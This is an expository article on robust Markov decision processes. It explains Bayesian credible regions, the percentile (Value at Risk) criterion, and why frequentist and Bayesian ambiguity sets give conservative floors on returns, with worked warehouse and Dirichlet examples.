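# Bayesian ambiguity sets and posterior credible regions in robust Markov decision processes

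## What does it mean to plan for a target confidence in returns?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which each choice affects the circumstances of the next. Operations researchers use MDPs to plan stock, production and medical treatment, and they are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to act. When the planner knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, computing the best plan is routine. In practice, the planner estimates those probabilities from limited data, and a plan that looks excellent under the estimates can perform worse than expected. One response is to accept somewhat lower average performance in exchange for a plan whose expected reward exceeds a stated floor with, say, 95% probability, given the remaining uncertainty about the model.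 Methods for finding such plans draw on Bayesian statistics, which expresses that uncertainty as a probability distribution over models, and on robust optimization, which optimizes for the worst model in a set.

### The model and its value function

An MDP consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ below 1. The planner multiplies a reward by γ once for every period of delay. For example, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, study an agency that stores relief goods during a slow disaster such as a famine or a drought. The state is the stock in hand and the action is the quantity to order. Holding goods, running short and disposing of expired items all cost money. Demand and donations fluctuate, so an order affects the probabilities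 of future stock levels but does not determine which one occurs.

A toy version has three stock levels: empty, low and full. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, for instance "order a standard lot whenever stock is below full". Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards under a given model. The value function v(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onward, so the return is the average of v over the possible initial states.

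The value of today's state is today's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. For a policy that takes action a in state s, this gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over next states s′. Suppose that empty, low and full stock have values 10, 15 and 20, and that γ is 0.9. When stock is low, a standard order gives a reward of 0.6 this period and leads to those three states with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The expected next value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 20 = 16. Then 0.6 + 0.9 × 16 = 15, which is the value assumed for low stock, so the equation holds for that state. For the optimal policy, the right-hand side becomes a maximum over actions. The value iteration algorithm starts from any guess at v and repeatedly applies this maximizing update to every state. Each round reduces the largest error to at most γ times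 its previous size.

### From a log of transitions to a posterior

The probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 come from an example in *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) in which the planner does not know them. The paper considers the batch setting, where the planner has a fixed log of past transitions and cannot experiment further, as often happens in medicine or agriculture. It assumes only that each next state in the log is drawn from the true transition probabilities, so any policy could have produced the log. In the example, the log holds ten transitions for the state and action in question, with three to the first state, two to the second and five to the third. In warehouse terms, the agency ordered a standard lot in ten periods of low stock and ended three of them empty, two low and five full.

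To turn these counts into a posterior, the planner needs a prior, a distribution over the possible probability vectors (p₁, p₂, p₃) before seeing data. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter φᵢ for each outcome and a density proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ raised to the power φᵢ − 1. When all three parameters equal 1, every exponent is zero and the prior is uniform. The probability of the ten observations is proportional to p₁³ p₂² p₃⁵. Multiplying the uniform prior by this gives a Dirichlet density with parameters 4, 3 and 6. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule, which is to add the counts to the prior's parameters.

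The mean of Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) is (4/13, 3/13, 6/13), or about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). This is close to the true distribution, but the posterior is wide. The probability of ending the period empty has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.12, so true values of 0.2 and 0.4 are both plausible. A log ten times as long, with the same proportions, would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.045.

A posterior over the whole model needs such a distribution for every state-action pair. If the planner treats the pairs as independent, data on one pair carry no information about another, and a pair that never occurs in the log keeps its prior. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) consider hierarchical models more practical when the log is small, because these models share information among states. Most of the methods need only a posterior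 that a computer can sample from.

### The percentile criterion

Each model that the planner draws from the posterior gives a fixed policy a different return, so the return is itself a random quantity with a distribution. Maximizing its mean takes no account of how low it may fall. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied criteria that do. In the version that matters here, the planner looks for the policy π and the largest number y that satisfy

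Pr[ρ(π, P) ≥ y] ≥ 1 − δ

This is the percentile criterion, where ρ(π, P) is the return of π under model P, the probability is over models drawn from the posterior, and δ is the failure probability the planner will tolerate.

For a fixed policy, the largest y that meets the condition is the Value at Risk (VaR) of the return at level δ, since the VaR of a random quantity X is the highest t for which Pr[X ≥ t] is at least 1 − δ. Optimizing the percentile criterion over policies is therefore the same as choosing the policy whose return has the highest VaR, as *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) also states.

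A simple return for the warehouse covers a single period, with reward 1 if any stock remains at the end and 0 otherwise. This return is 1 − p₁. Under Dirichlet(4, 3, 6) it follows a Beta(9, 4) distribution (the Beta is the Dirichlet for two outcomes), with mean 0.69 and a 5% quantile of about 0.47. An agency that quotes the mean promises stock in 69% of such periods, but it can promise only about 47% if the promise must hold with 95% posterior probability.

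The choice of δ can change which policy the criterion selects. Suppose policy A returns 10 under models that carry 90% of the posterior probability and 2 under the others, while policy B returns 7 under every model. A has the higher mean, 9.2. At δ = 0.05, A's floor is only 2, so the criterion selects B. At δ = 0.2, A's floor is 10, so the criterion selects A. That floor would still be 10 if A returned −100 instead of 2 under the remaining models, because VaR limits the probability of a shortfall but not its size.

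Setting δ to 0.5 maximizes the median return, and setting it to 0 requires a floor that holds under every possible model. With a Dirichlet posterior, a floor that strict is useless, as Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out, because no finite log rules out any probability vector, including one under which the warehouse always runs empty. A useful floor therefore requires some tolerance for failure. Behzadian and colleagues also value the number y itself, because if the best available floor is too low, the people responsible learn this before deployment and can gather more data or keep their existing policy. When the model uses costs instead of rewards, the floor becomes a ceiling, which Meraklı and Küçükyavuz interpret as the budget that covers the expected cost with the stated probability.

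### Doubt about the model and luck within it

The percentile criterion addresses uncertainty about the model, often called epistemic uncertainty, but not the randomness of transitions within a model. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate the two with thought experiments. In the first, someone runs a policy many times in a single known MDP and gets a different total each time because transitions are random. In the second, someone draws many MDPs from the posterior, runs the same policy many times in each, and compares the averages. Variation among these averages reflects uncertainty about the model. The criterion excludes transition randomness because the expected value ρ(π, P) already averages over it.

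A 95% floor on the return applies to the policy's average return under an uncertain model, so more than 5% of actual runs may end below it. A warehouse can have a terrible year even under a model in which the policy does well on average. Other methods address that risk. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017), for example, optimizes quantiles of the total reward within a known MDP. Both literatures use the term VaR, which can cause confusion. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz justify focusing on model uncertainty for decisions repeated over many cases, such as stocking many different relief items. Good and bad luck then largely cancel across items, while an error in the model remains. This argument is weaker for a policy that will run only once.

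### Robust MDPs

Optimizing the percentile criterion exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. For the Dirichlet case, Delage and Mannor maximize a second-order approximation to the mean return. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, the resulting policy's value is within order 1/√(δN) of the best percentile value, where N is the number of observations for the least observed state-action pair. The guarantee is therefore weak if even one pair has few observations. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz replace the posterior with a finite set of scenarios and use mixed-integer programming, which handles correlated parameters but is still a hard combinatorial problem.

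The more common route is the robust MDP. The planner picks an ambiguity set 𝒫 of models and solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P)

as if an opponent, seeing the policy, chose the worst model in the set. This does not yet make the problem easy. For general sets it is also NP-hard, even when the set is convex, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recalls. It becomes tractable when the set is rectangular, meaning that it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s, a) of probability vectors for each state and action, and that any combination of their members counts as a model in 𝒫. The opponent's choice at one pair then places no restriction on the choice at another. A looser variant, s-rectangularity, separates the states but allows links among the actions within a state. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024)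 shows that, in full generality, these two kinds of set are the only ones for which solving a fixed-point equation of the Bellman type solves the robust MDP.

For the fully rectangular kind, the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

For the warehouse with low stock and a standard order, let 𝒫(s, a) contain every probability vector whose entries differ from the posterior mean by at most 0.4 in total, an illustrative radius. The worst vector in this set shifts 0.2 of probability from full to empty. With the next-state values held at 10, 15 and 20, the expected next value drops from 15.8 to 13.8, and the bracket from 14.8 to 13.0. Value iteration with this inner minimum converges as the ordinary version does. The extra computation can be slight. For sets that bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution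 lies from another, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) found in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the robust recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the original.

Rectangularity also has the drawback of making the planner prepare for worst cases that can't both be true. For example, the worst case for ordering might be that donations have stopped, while the worst case for waiting might be that they are about to surge.

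### Credible regions and confidence regions

The planner still has to choose the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses the observed history to derive a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. A Bayesian planner can instead use a credible region, which holds a chosen share of the posterior probability. A typical one is a ball around the posterior mean, just large enough to contain that share of posterior samples.

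Frequentist and Bayesian guarantees can both come with a figure such as 90%, but the figure means something different in each. Petrik and Russell explain that the frequentist guarantee treats the true model as fixed and the dataset as random. If the agency repeatedly collected ten observations from the same warehouse, at least 90% of the resulting regions would contain the true probabilities. This does not give the probability that the particular region built from the counts 3, 2 and 5 contains them. The Bayesian guarantee treats the dataset as fixed at those counts and the model as random, and 90% of the posterior probability lies inside this one region. This is more directly relevant to a planner who must act on a single log, but it depends on the prior. With a badly chosen prior, the region may miss the true probabilities far more than 10% of the time.

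A frequentist region that has to work for every possible model can be very large. One standard construction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, allows a total absolute deviation from the observed frequencies of √((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)), for S states, A actions and n observations of a state-action pair. With three states, one action, ten observations and δ = 0.1, this is about 1.05, more than half the maximum possible deviation of 2 between probability vectors. Petrik and Russell judge that credible regions can be much less conservative when the prior is informative, but require more computation.

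Either kind of region gives a floor on the return by the same argument, which Behzadian and colleagues state for the Bayesian case. Suppose the ambiguity set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, the robust policy's true return is at least its return under the worst model in the set. That worst-case return is therefore a floor that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the set. The argument shows that covering the true model with this probability is sufficient for the floor, but not that it is necessary. In the one-period warehouse, the 47% floor came from the distribution of a single number, 1 − p₁, without a region for the full vector.

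## How does a posterior become a robust planning problem?

In the one-period warehouse, the planner had one policy to assess, and its return depended on one uncertain number. Assessing a single policy is still easy in longer problems. The planner draws a few thousand models from the posterior, computes the policy's return under each, and takes the 5% quantile. Finding the policy with the highest 5% quantile is much harder. A problem with 20 states and two actions has 2²⁰ policies, more than a million, and value iteration can no longer find the best one without checking them.

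### Why the search over policies is hard

Value iteration works because the best action in a state depends only on the action's reward and the values of the possible next states. Under the percentile criterion, the best action can also depend on what the policy does in other states. Suppose the relief agency has two depots, north and south, and is equally likely to start from either, so its return is the average over the two. At each depot, a cautious order returns 8, while an ambitious order returns 10, or 0 if that depot's supplier is unreliable. The posterior gives a 4% probability that only the northern supplier is unreliable, a 4% probability that only the southern one is, and a 92% probability that both are reliable. The agency tolerates a failure probability of 5%.

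Considered alone, each depot should order ambitiously, because its return is then at least 10 with 96% probability. If both do so, the average return is 10 with probability 92% and 5 otherwise, so the floor is only 5. Two cautious orders give a floor of 8. The best policy is to order ambitiously at one depot and cautiously at the other, which gives a floor of 9. The right order in the north depends on the order in the south, even though neither depot ever leads to the other, because the 5% allowance for failure covers both depots together.

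With many depots, the agency has to choose which ambitious orders to fit into that allowance. Each order adds some gain and some probability of failure. If any one failure is ruinous, the agency wants to maximize total gain while keeping the sum of the failure probabilities at or below δ. This is the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit, and it is NP-hard.

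Only the rewards are uncertain in this example. That agrees with Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, who reports that percentile optimization stays NP-hard even when the planner knows the transitions. (Normally distributed rewards with known transitions are an exception, which convex solvers can handle.)

Mixed-integer programs over a finite set of scenarios can still solve small problems exactly. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, Steimle (2021) describes programs that use binary variables for the policy and a separate set of continuous variables for the value function under each model. With 20 states and 1,000 sampled models, such a program needs 20,000 value variables. According to Steimle, these programs had until then solved only small MDPs.

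### Delage and Mannor's approximation

For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor maximize a second-order approximation of the mean return instead of one of the percentile. They need to approximate the mean return because it differs from the return under the mean model.

The value under the posterior mean model can differ from the posterior mean of the value. For example, suppose a donor gives one unit per period until withdrawing, and renews each period with unknown probability p. With discount factor γ = 0.9, the expected discounted value of the donations is 1/(1 − 0.9p). Starting from a uniform prior, seven renewals and one withdrawal give a Beta(8, 2) posterior with mean 0.8. The value at that mean is 1/(1 − 0.72), or 3.57, but the posterior mean of the value is 4.14. It is higher because the value is convex in p, so high values of p raise the average more than low values reduce it.

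In general, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under a fixed policy, r the vector of its rewards, and I the identity matrix. The Bellman equation then has the solution v = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Write P as its posterior mean P̄ plus an error Δ, and write X for (I − γP̄)⁻¹. Expanding the inverse gives

v = Xr + γXΔXr + γ²XΔXΔXr + …

Here Xr is the value function under the mean model. The term with a single Δ averages to zero over the posterior because the error has mean zero. The term with two Δs leaves a correction that depends on the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities, which have simple formulas under the Dirichlet distribution. A probability with posterior mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(φ + 1), where φ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The second-order approximation stops at this term. For the donor it gives 3.57 + 0.54 = 4.11, close to the exact 4.14. Mannor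 says the approximation is good because most third-order terms cancel, and that the solvers of 2007 could handle up to about 1,000 states in practice.

Maximizing the mean return can give a high floor because the mean and the floor get closer as data accumulate. If a policy's return has posterior standard deviation σ, then by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality its δ-quantile is at most σ√((1 − δ)/δ) below its mean. The standard deviation shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is again the number of observations of the least-observed state-action pair. The gap is therefore at most of order 1/√(δN), the same order as the error bound that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues quote. At δ = 0.05 the factor 1/√δ is about 4.5, and halving the bound requires four times as many observations of that pair.

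With little data the gap can be large, as with the donor, whose 5% quantile is about 2.06, half the mean. Estimates from a large log may also be more uncertain than its size suggests. Mannor describes a 64-state model of a clothing retailer's catalog mailings, with the records of 1.7 million customers. Across 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each, the estimated average value had a standard deviation of $2, on estimates between roughly $24 and $31.

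Another weakness of the approximation is that it does not use δ, so an agency that tolerates 5% failure gets the same policy as one that tolerates 20%. The method also depends on convenient formulas for the posterior. Behzadian and colleagues left Delage and Mannor's gradient-style methods out of their experiments because they could not handle the general posteriors in the test problems.

### From a set of models to a floor

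Robust planning gives up the exact optimum too, but in exchange it produces a floor at the chosen confidence level for any posterior. With 𝒫 for the ambiguity set, P for the true model, π̂ for the robust policy and ρ̂ for its worst-case return, the proof of that floor in Behzadian and colleagues comes down to one line:

Pr[ρ(π̂, P) ≥ ρ̂] ≥ Pr[P ∈ 𝒫] ≥ 1 − δ

The proof does not require π̂ to be the best robust policy, so the worst-case return of any policy over 𝒫 is a valid lower bound for that policy. A planner who stops the computation early or prefers a simpler policy can still report such a bound. Since π̂ and ρ̂ together satisfy the condition of the percentile criterion, ρ̂ cannot exceed the criterion's best value. Robust planning can therefore understate the return achievable at the chosen confidence, but it cannot overstate it as long as the set has the claimed coverage.

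The planner still has to construct such a set. The two standard constructions put a ball around an estimate of each transition vector and measure distance by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences between entries. They differ in how they choose the radius.

### The Hoeffding set

A planner without a prior can center the ball on the observed frequencies and use the frequentist radius introduced earlier, ψ = √((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)). This radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of n independent 0-or-1 outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. The inequality applies to one event at a time, such as "the period ends with full stock", but the planner needs a bound for the whole probability vector.

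Petrik and Russell use the fact that the L1 distance between two probability vectors is twice the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one group of states. If the observed frequencies are (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and the true probabilities are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the distance is 0.2, and the values for full stock, a group of one state, differ by 0.1. For any fixed group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a difference of ψ/2 or more by exp(−nψ²/2). There are 2^S groups, so the probability that at least one has such a difference is at most 2^S exp(−nψ²/2). Setting this equal to δ/(SA), the failure probability allowed at a single state-action pair, and solving for ψ gives the formula.

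With 20 states, 2 actions, 50 observations of each state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the ratio SA/δ is 800 and its logarithm is 6.68. The factor 2²⁰ adds 13.86 to the logarithm, so the radius is √(0.04 × 20.55), or about 0.91. Even after 2,000 observed transitions, the opponent can therefore move about 0.45 of the probability from the best next states to the worst. If the next states have values between 10 and 20, this can lower the expected next value by about 4.5, and the opponent can do it again at every step.

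Most of the radius comes from the 2^S term. Without it, the radius would be 0.52. With it, and still with 50 observations per pair, the radius rises to 1.18 for 40 states and 1.76 for 100 states. From 132 states on, it exceeds 2, the largest possible distance, so the set contains every probability vector and the log no longer restricts the opponent. The radius grows at a rate close to √S, because the exponential is inside a logarithm and a square root, although Petrik and Russell describe the size of the set as growing linearly with the number of states. Their conclusion about data still holds. Keeping the radius constant requires a number of observations per pair roughly proportional to S, and the number of pairs also grows with S, so the whole log must grow roughly as S². For 20 states, cutting the radius to 0.2 would take about 1,030 observations per pair, or about 41,000 in all.

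Petrik and Russell also calculated how much of this a planner could avoid by knowing something about the value function. If the planner knows that more stock is never worse than less, the opponent always moves probability down the same ordering. Only groups of the form "this stock level or higher" then matter, and there are about S of these instead of 2^S. The term inside the logarithm becomes S²A/δ, and the radius in the example falls from 0.91 to 0.62. Few problems have a guaranteed ordering, and the algorithm must also keep its value functions in that order. Petrik and Russell present the result mainly to show how loose the standard bound is.

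A cruder fix is to treat any transition that never occurs in the log as impossible. Petrik and Russell apply a version of this to the Hoeffding sets in their experiments, since many real transitions lead to only a few states. This makes the sets smaller, but it can exclude transitions that are possible. A transition with a probability of 2% has a 36% chance of never appearing in 50 observations.

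### Reading the radius from posterior draws

A Bayesian planner can measure the spread of the posterior directly instead of using the inequality. Petrik and Russell, and Behzadian and colleagues, use the following procedure for each state-action pair.

1. Draw m models from the posterior. Each one supplies a probability vector for the pair.
2. Average the m vectors. The result is the center of the ball.
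3. Compute the L1 distance of each drawn vector from the center.
4. Sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Take as the radius the distance at the 1 − δ/(SA) quantile, which is position (1 − δ/(SA))m in the sorted list, rounded up.

For the low-stock warehouse with posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6), the center is about (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), and a draw of (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) is 0.28 away. In the problem with 20 states and 2 actions, δ/(SA) is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. With 10,000 draws, the planner uses the 9,988th smallest distance as the radius, which leaves only 12 draws outside the ball. The radius therefore depends on the extreme tail of the sample, so the estimate is poor when the planner takes few draws.

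The factor 2^S disappears because the planner no longer has to guard against every group of states separately. If the 50 observations of a pair spread evenly over 20 next states and the prior is a uniform Dirichlet, a rough calculation gives a radius of about 0.6, compared with 0.91 for the Hoeffding set. The method needs no formula for the posterior, so it also works with hierarchical models and others that require sampling. If the prior excludes a transition, every draw gives it probability zero, and so does the center. The ball could still let the opponent put probability there, so Behzadian and colleagues add a constraint that forbids it.

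Sorting is fast, but drawing thousands of models from a complicated posterior may be slow. Petrik and Russell accept the extra computation because their methods are meant for problems where data, not computing time, are scarce.

### One failure allowance for every state and action

The planner asked for 95% confidence, but the last step uses the 99.875% quantile at each pair because a rectangular set contains the true model only if every one of its balls contains the true vector for its pair. If the planner used 95% balls at all 40 pairs, and the pairs were independent, the whole set would contain the true model with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

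By the union bound, if the probability of missing the true transition vector is at most δ/(SA) at each state-action pair, the probability of missing it at one or more of the SA pairs is at most SA × δ/(SA) = δ. This step is worth checking in an implementation, because the pseudocode in Petrik and Russell's appendix takes the quantile at 1 − δ, while their theorem requires 1 − δ/(SA).

For independent pairs, the union bound is nearly tight. Forty balls with 99.875% coverage each jointly contain the true model with probability 95.12%, just above the 95% target. The balls are large because they must cover all 40 vectors at once, so a sharper inequality would not help. The bound can be much looser under a hierarchical posterior, where joint coverage could be as high as 99.875% if the same draws tend to miss at every pair. Behzadian and colleagues call the union-bound construction impractical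 when the number of states and actions is large, and point out that their guarantee does not depend on it. The planner could, for example, draw complete models, record the largest distance over all pairs in each one, and use the 95% quantile of those maxima as a common radius. The resulting set has the right joint coverage by construction, whatever the correlations.

A Bayesian planner can also use slightly smaller ambiguity sets by counting only the state-action pairs its policy uses. Once the log is fixed, so is the robust policy, and its floor depends on one transition vector per state, the one for the action it takes there. A failure probability of δ/S at each pair is therefore enough to guarantee that policy's floor, which in the example means 0.0025 instead of 0.00125. Using δ/(SA) guarantees the floors of all policies simultaneously.

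A frequentist set, by contrast, must cover the actions that the planner might have chosen under other logs, as well as the ones chosen under this log. Frequentist analysis treats the log as random, so the chosen policy varies with it, and the planner tends to choose policies that look better in the log than they are. Mannor illustrates the effect with fair coins. The highest observed average among several coins tends to exceed one half, even though each average is unbiased. With two coins tossed once each, the expected maximum is 0.75.

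### How high the floors are in practice

Behzadian and colleagues computed 95% floors with both kinds of set on five test problems. They report the gap between the floor and the best return under the mean model, as a fraction of the size of that return. A loss of 0.60 thus means that the floor lies 60% of that return below it. These are the results for plain L1 balls:

| Test problem | States | Credible region | Frequentist region |
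|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, a standard six-state benchmark | 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Machine replacement | 10 | 1.56 | 5.83 |
| Population growth of a pest species | about 50 | 5.24 | 5.66 |
| Inventory management | about 30 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Cart-pole, balancing a pole on a cart | 200 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The frequentist regions use a bound very close to the Hoeffding formula. The credible region gave a higher floor on every problem, but the difference was large only on machine replacement, where a device wears out over ten states, two repair actions can restore it, and the prior is a Dirichlet. On cart-pole the two floors are almost identical. Part of each loss would remain even under exact percentile optimization, since no policy can be expected to guarantee its mean-model return with 95% confidence. Even so, with a loss of 0.97 on the inventory problem or 5.24 on the population problem, the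 floor would be of very little use to a manager.

The prior explains some of the variation. Petrik and Russell found only a slight gain over Hoeffding sets on RiverSwim when they used a uniform Dirichlet prior, which carries no information about how the probabilities of different next states relate to each other. They found a much larger gain with an informative prior in a one-step stock problem. The warehouse in that problem holds five units and places no order. Demand is normal with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, whose prior is centered on 3. The mean determines the whole transition vector, so each observation of demand sharpens the estimate of all five probabilities. A planner who can justify this kind of structure gets a much smaller set from the same data. If the structure is wrong, for instance because demand comes in occasional large bursts, the set will be just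 as small, but its 95% credibility level will no longer apply to the real warehouse.

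## Why is a credible region larger than the target requires?

Even when the prior is sound, the lower bound on return computed from a 95% credible region usually holds with more than 95% posterior probability. This is because the region gives a valid worst case for every possible value function at once, while the planner uses only one. The region is therefore larger than it needs to be. The difference is small when an action has two possible outcomes and can be very large when it has dozens.

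The effect is smallest in the one-period warehouse. The agency cares only whether the period ends with any stock, and the probability p₁ that it ends empty has a Beta(4, 9) posterior. The central 95% credible interval for p₁ runs from 0.10 to 0.57, so planning for its worst value gives a floor of 0.43 on the probability of having stock. But p₁ exceeds 0.57 with a probability of only 2.5%, so this floor holds with 97.5% probability. The interval also excludes the 2.5% of the posterior below 0.10, where the warehouse rarely runs empty and the floor holds anyway. The floor of 0.47 calculated earlier excludes only the top 5% of the posterior, so it holds with exactly 95% probability.

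### Three guarantees

Take one state-action pair, and let p̃ be its unknown transition vector, distributed according to the posterior. For any vector v of next-state values, the expected next value is p̃·v, the sum of p̃(s′)v(s′). An ambiguity set 𝒫 gives a worst case m(v), which is the smallest value of p·v for any p in 𝒫. With an allowed failure probability of α at this pair, a planner could require m(v) to be a valid floor in any of three senses, listed from strongest to weakest:

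- Joint guarantee: Pr[p̃·v ≥ m(v) for all v] ≥ 1 − α.
- Separate guarantee: Pr[p̃·v ≥ m(v)] ≥ 1 − α, for each v.
- Fitted guarantee: Pr[p̃·v̂ ≥ m(v̂)] ≥ 1 − α, where v̂ is the robust value function that the planner computes.

Petrik and Russell set out the same three conditions to explain why confidence regions are too conservative. The joint and separate guarantees differ only in where "for all v" stands. The joint guarantee puts it inside the probability, so the models on which any floor fails must have total probability at most α. The separate guarantee puts it outside, so the limit applies to each value vector separately, and the floors for different vectors can fail on different models.

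In the warehouse example, the interval from 0.12 to 0.53 runs between the 5% and 95% posterior quantiles of p₁. The agency's floor on the probability of having stock fails if p₁ is above 0.53, which has probability 5%. A landlord who hopes to find the warehouse empty has the opposite value vector, so the landlord's floor fails if p₁ is below 0.12, which also has probability 5%. Each floor holds with probability 95%, so the interval satisfies the separate guarantee at that level. But the probability that one of the two floors fails is 10%, so the interval satisfies the joint guarantee only at 90%.

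Every credible region satisfies the joint guarantee, because if p̃ lies in 𝒫, then p̃·v is at least the minimum over 𝒫 for every v. The converse also holds when 𝒫 is closed and convex. If p̃ lies outside such a set, some hyperplane separates the two, and some value vector v perpendicular to that hyperplane makes p̃·v fall below the minimum over 𝒫.

### Why one value function is enough

The planner needs a floor on the return of the robust policy π̂. Its robust value function v̂ satisfies

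v̂(s) = r(s, π̂(s)) + γ m(v̂)

at every state, where m is the worst case over the set for that state and the policy's action there. Suppose that the true expected next value of v̂ is at least m(v̂) in every state. Replacing m(v̂) by the true expectation then leaves the right-hand side the same or raises it. In other words, v̂ ≤ Tv̂, where T is the ordinary Bellman update for π̂ under the true model.

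T preserves inequalities because higher next-state values can only raise the result. Applying it repeatedly to v̂ ≤ Tv̂ therefore gives v̂ ≤ Tv̂ ≤ T²v̂ and so on, a sequence that converges to the true value function of π̂. The robust value is a lower bound on the true value in every state, which Petrik and Russell state as a lemma. The lemma's only condition on the ambiguity set concerns the vector v̂, so a guarantee for that vector is sufficient. Setting α to δ/S at each state and applying the union bound gives a lower bound on the whole return with probability at least 1 − δ.

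The argument also requires v̂ to be fixed under the posterior, which it is, because the planner computes it from the log, the prior and the ambiguity set, all of which are known. The true value function depends on the unknown model, so it is random under the posterior, but the lemma places no condition on it. Petrik and Russel call this distinction subtle but crucial. The argument does not carry over to frequentist guarantees, which treat the log as random, so that v̂ varies with it.

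Even a Bayesian planner can break the condition by accident. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2019) describes a planner who uses a separate dataset, not included in the posterior, to choose among several equally good robust solutions. The choice then depends on information about the true parameters that the posterior lacks, so the stated probability may no longer apply. Including all the data in the posterior fixes this.

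The fitted guarantee is difficult to use in practice because v̂ depends on the set and the set has to suit v̂. Algorithms that exploit the gap have to construct the two together or avoid constructing a set. The separate guarantee avoids this circularity but requires a somewhat larger set. If a set gives a valid floor for each vector fixed in advance, it gives one for whatever v̂ the computation produces.

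Neither guarantee makes the planner's floor equal to the best percentile value, because both still divide the failure allowance among the states. In general, no Bellman equation can eliminate this gap. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* that, under mild conditions, dynamic programming works only for the worst case, the best case and the mean.

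### A ceiling on every credible region

Suppose that 𝒫 contains p̃ with posterior probability at least 1 − α. For any fixed v,

Pr[p̃·v ≥ m(v)] ≥ Pr[p̃ ∈ 𝒫] ≥ 1 − α, and therefore m(v) ≤ VaR_α[p̃·v].

The last step follows from the definition of VaR, so no credible region, whatever its shape, can give a higher floor than the VaR. A region's floor is lower than the VaR whenever too many models outside the region have an expected next value of at least m(v). Those models satisfy the floor but do not count toward the region's coverage.

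When v is known, a planner can achieve the highest guarantee possible at the required confidence level, which is VaR_α[p̃·v]. Petrik and Russell use the set of all probability vectors p with p·v ≥ VaR_α[p̃·v], which is the part of the probability simplex on one side of a flat boundary. The lowest value of p·v in this set is the VaR, and any other set with the same minimum must lie inside it.

That half-space has posterior probability at least 1 − α, so it is also a credible region. The inefficiency therefore comes from combining the coverage requirement with a shape that ignores v. A ball around the posterior mean leaves out models on every side, including those with unusually high values. The half-space leaves out only models with low values, but it is nearly useless for other value vectors. In the warehouse example, the half-space for the agency contains every p₁ from 0 to 0.53. This gives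 the agency its exact floor of 0.47 but the landlord a floor of zero.

### The Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example

Behzadian et al. and Lobo et al. illustrate the gap with the same small problem. One action leads from the initial state to one of three terminal states, with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior for the three transition probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), and the planner allows a failure probability of δ = 0.2. Only one transition vector is uncertain, so no union bound is needed.

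The return is 0.25(p₁ + p₂) − p₃, or 0.25 − 1.25p₃, so it depends only on p₃. The posterior of p₃ is Beta(1, 20), for which Pr[p₃ ≤ x] = 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. Setting this to 0.8 gives x = 1 − 0.2^(1/20), or about 0.0773. The highest lower bound on the return that holds with 80% probability is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.0773, or about 0.153. The posterior mean of the return is 0.190.

For the credible region, Lobo and colleagues draw 100 posterior samples and obtain an L1 ball of radius 0.277 around the mean. The opponent can move probability equal to half the radius, 0.1385, to the state with reward −1. This raises p₃ from its mean of 0.0476 to 0.1861, which gives a floor of about 0.017. The floor fails if the true p₃ exceeds 0.1861, which happens with probability 0.8139²⁰, or 1.6%, although the planner allowed a 20% risk of failure.

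The published figures differ from these exact ones and from each other. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17 for the VaR. A floor of 0.17 would hold with a probability of only 73%, but sampling error could explain the difference, because an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.012. Their figure for the credible region, 0.025, comes from rounding the worst-case p₃ to 0.18. Behzadian and colleagues report 0.16 for a set whose shape they fit to the rewards and −0.06 for an ordinary ball. A set with 80% coverage cannot give 0.16, because the ceiling is 0.153. The −0.06 would require a radius of about 0.40, but the weights and budget they state, read as an L1 ball, give a radius of 0.17 and a floor of about 0.08.

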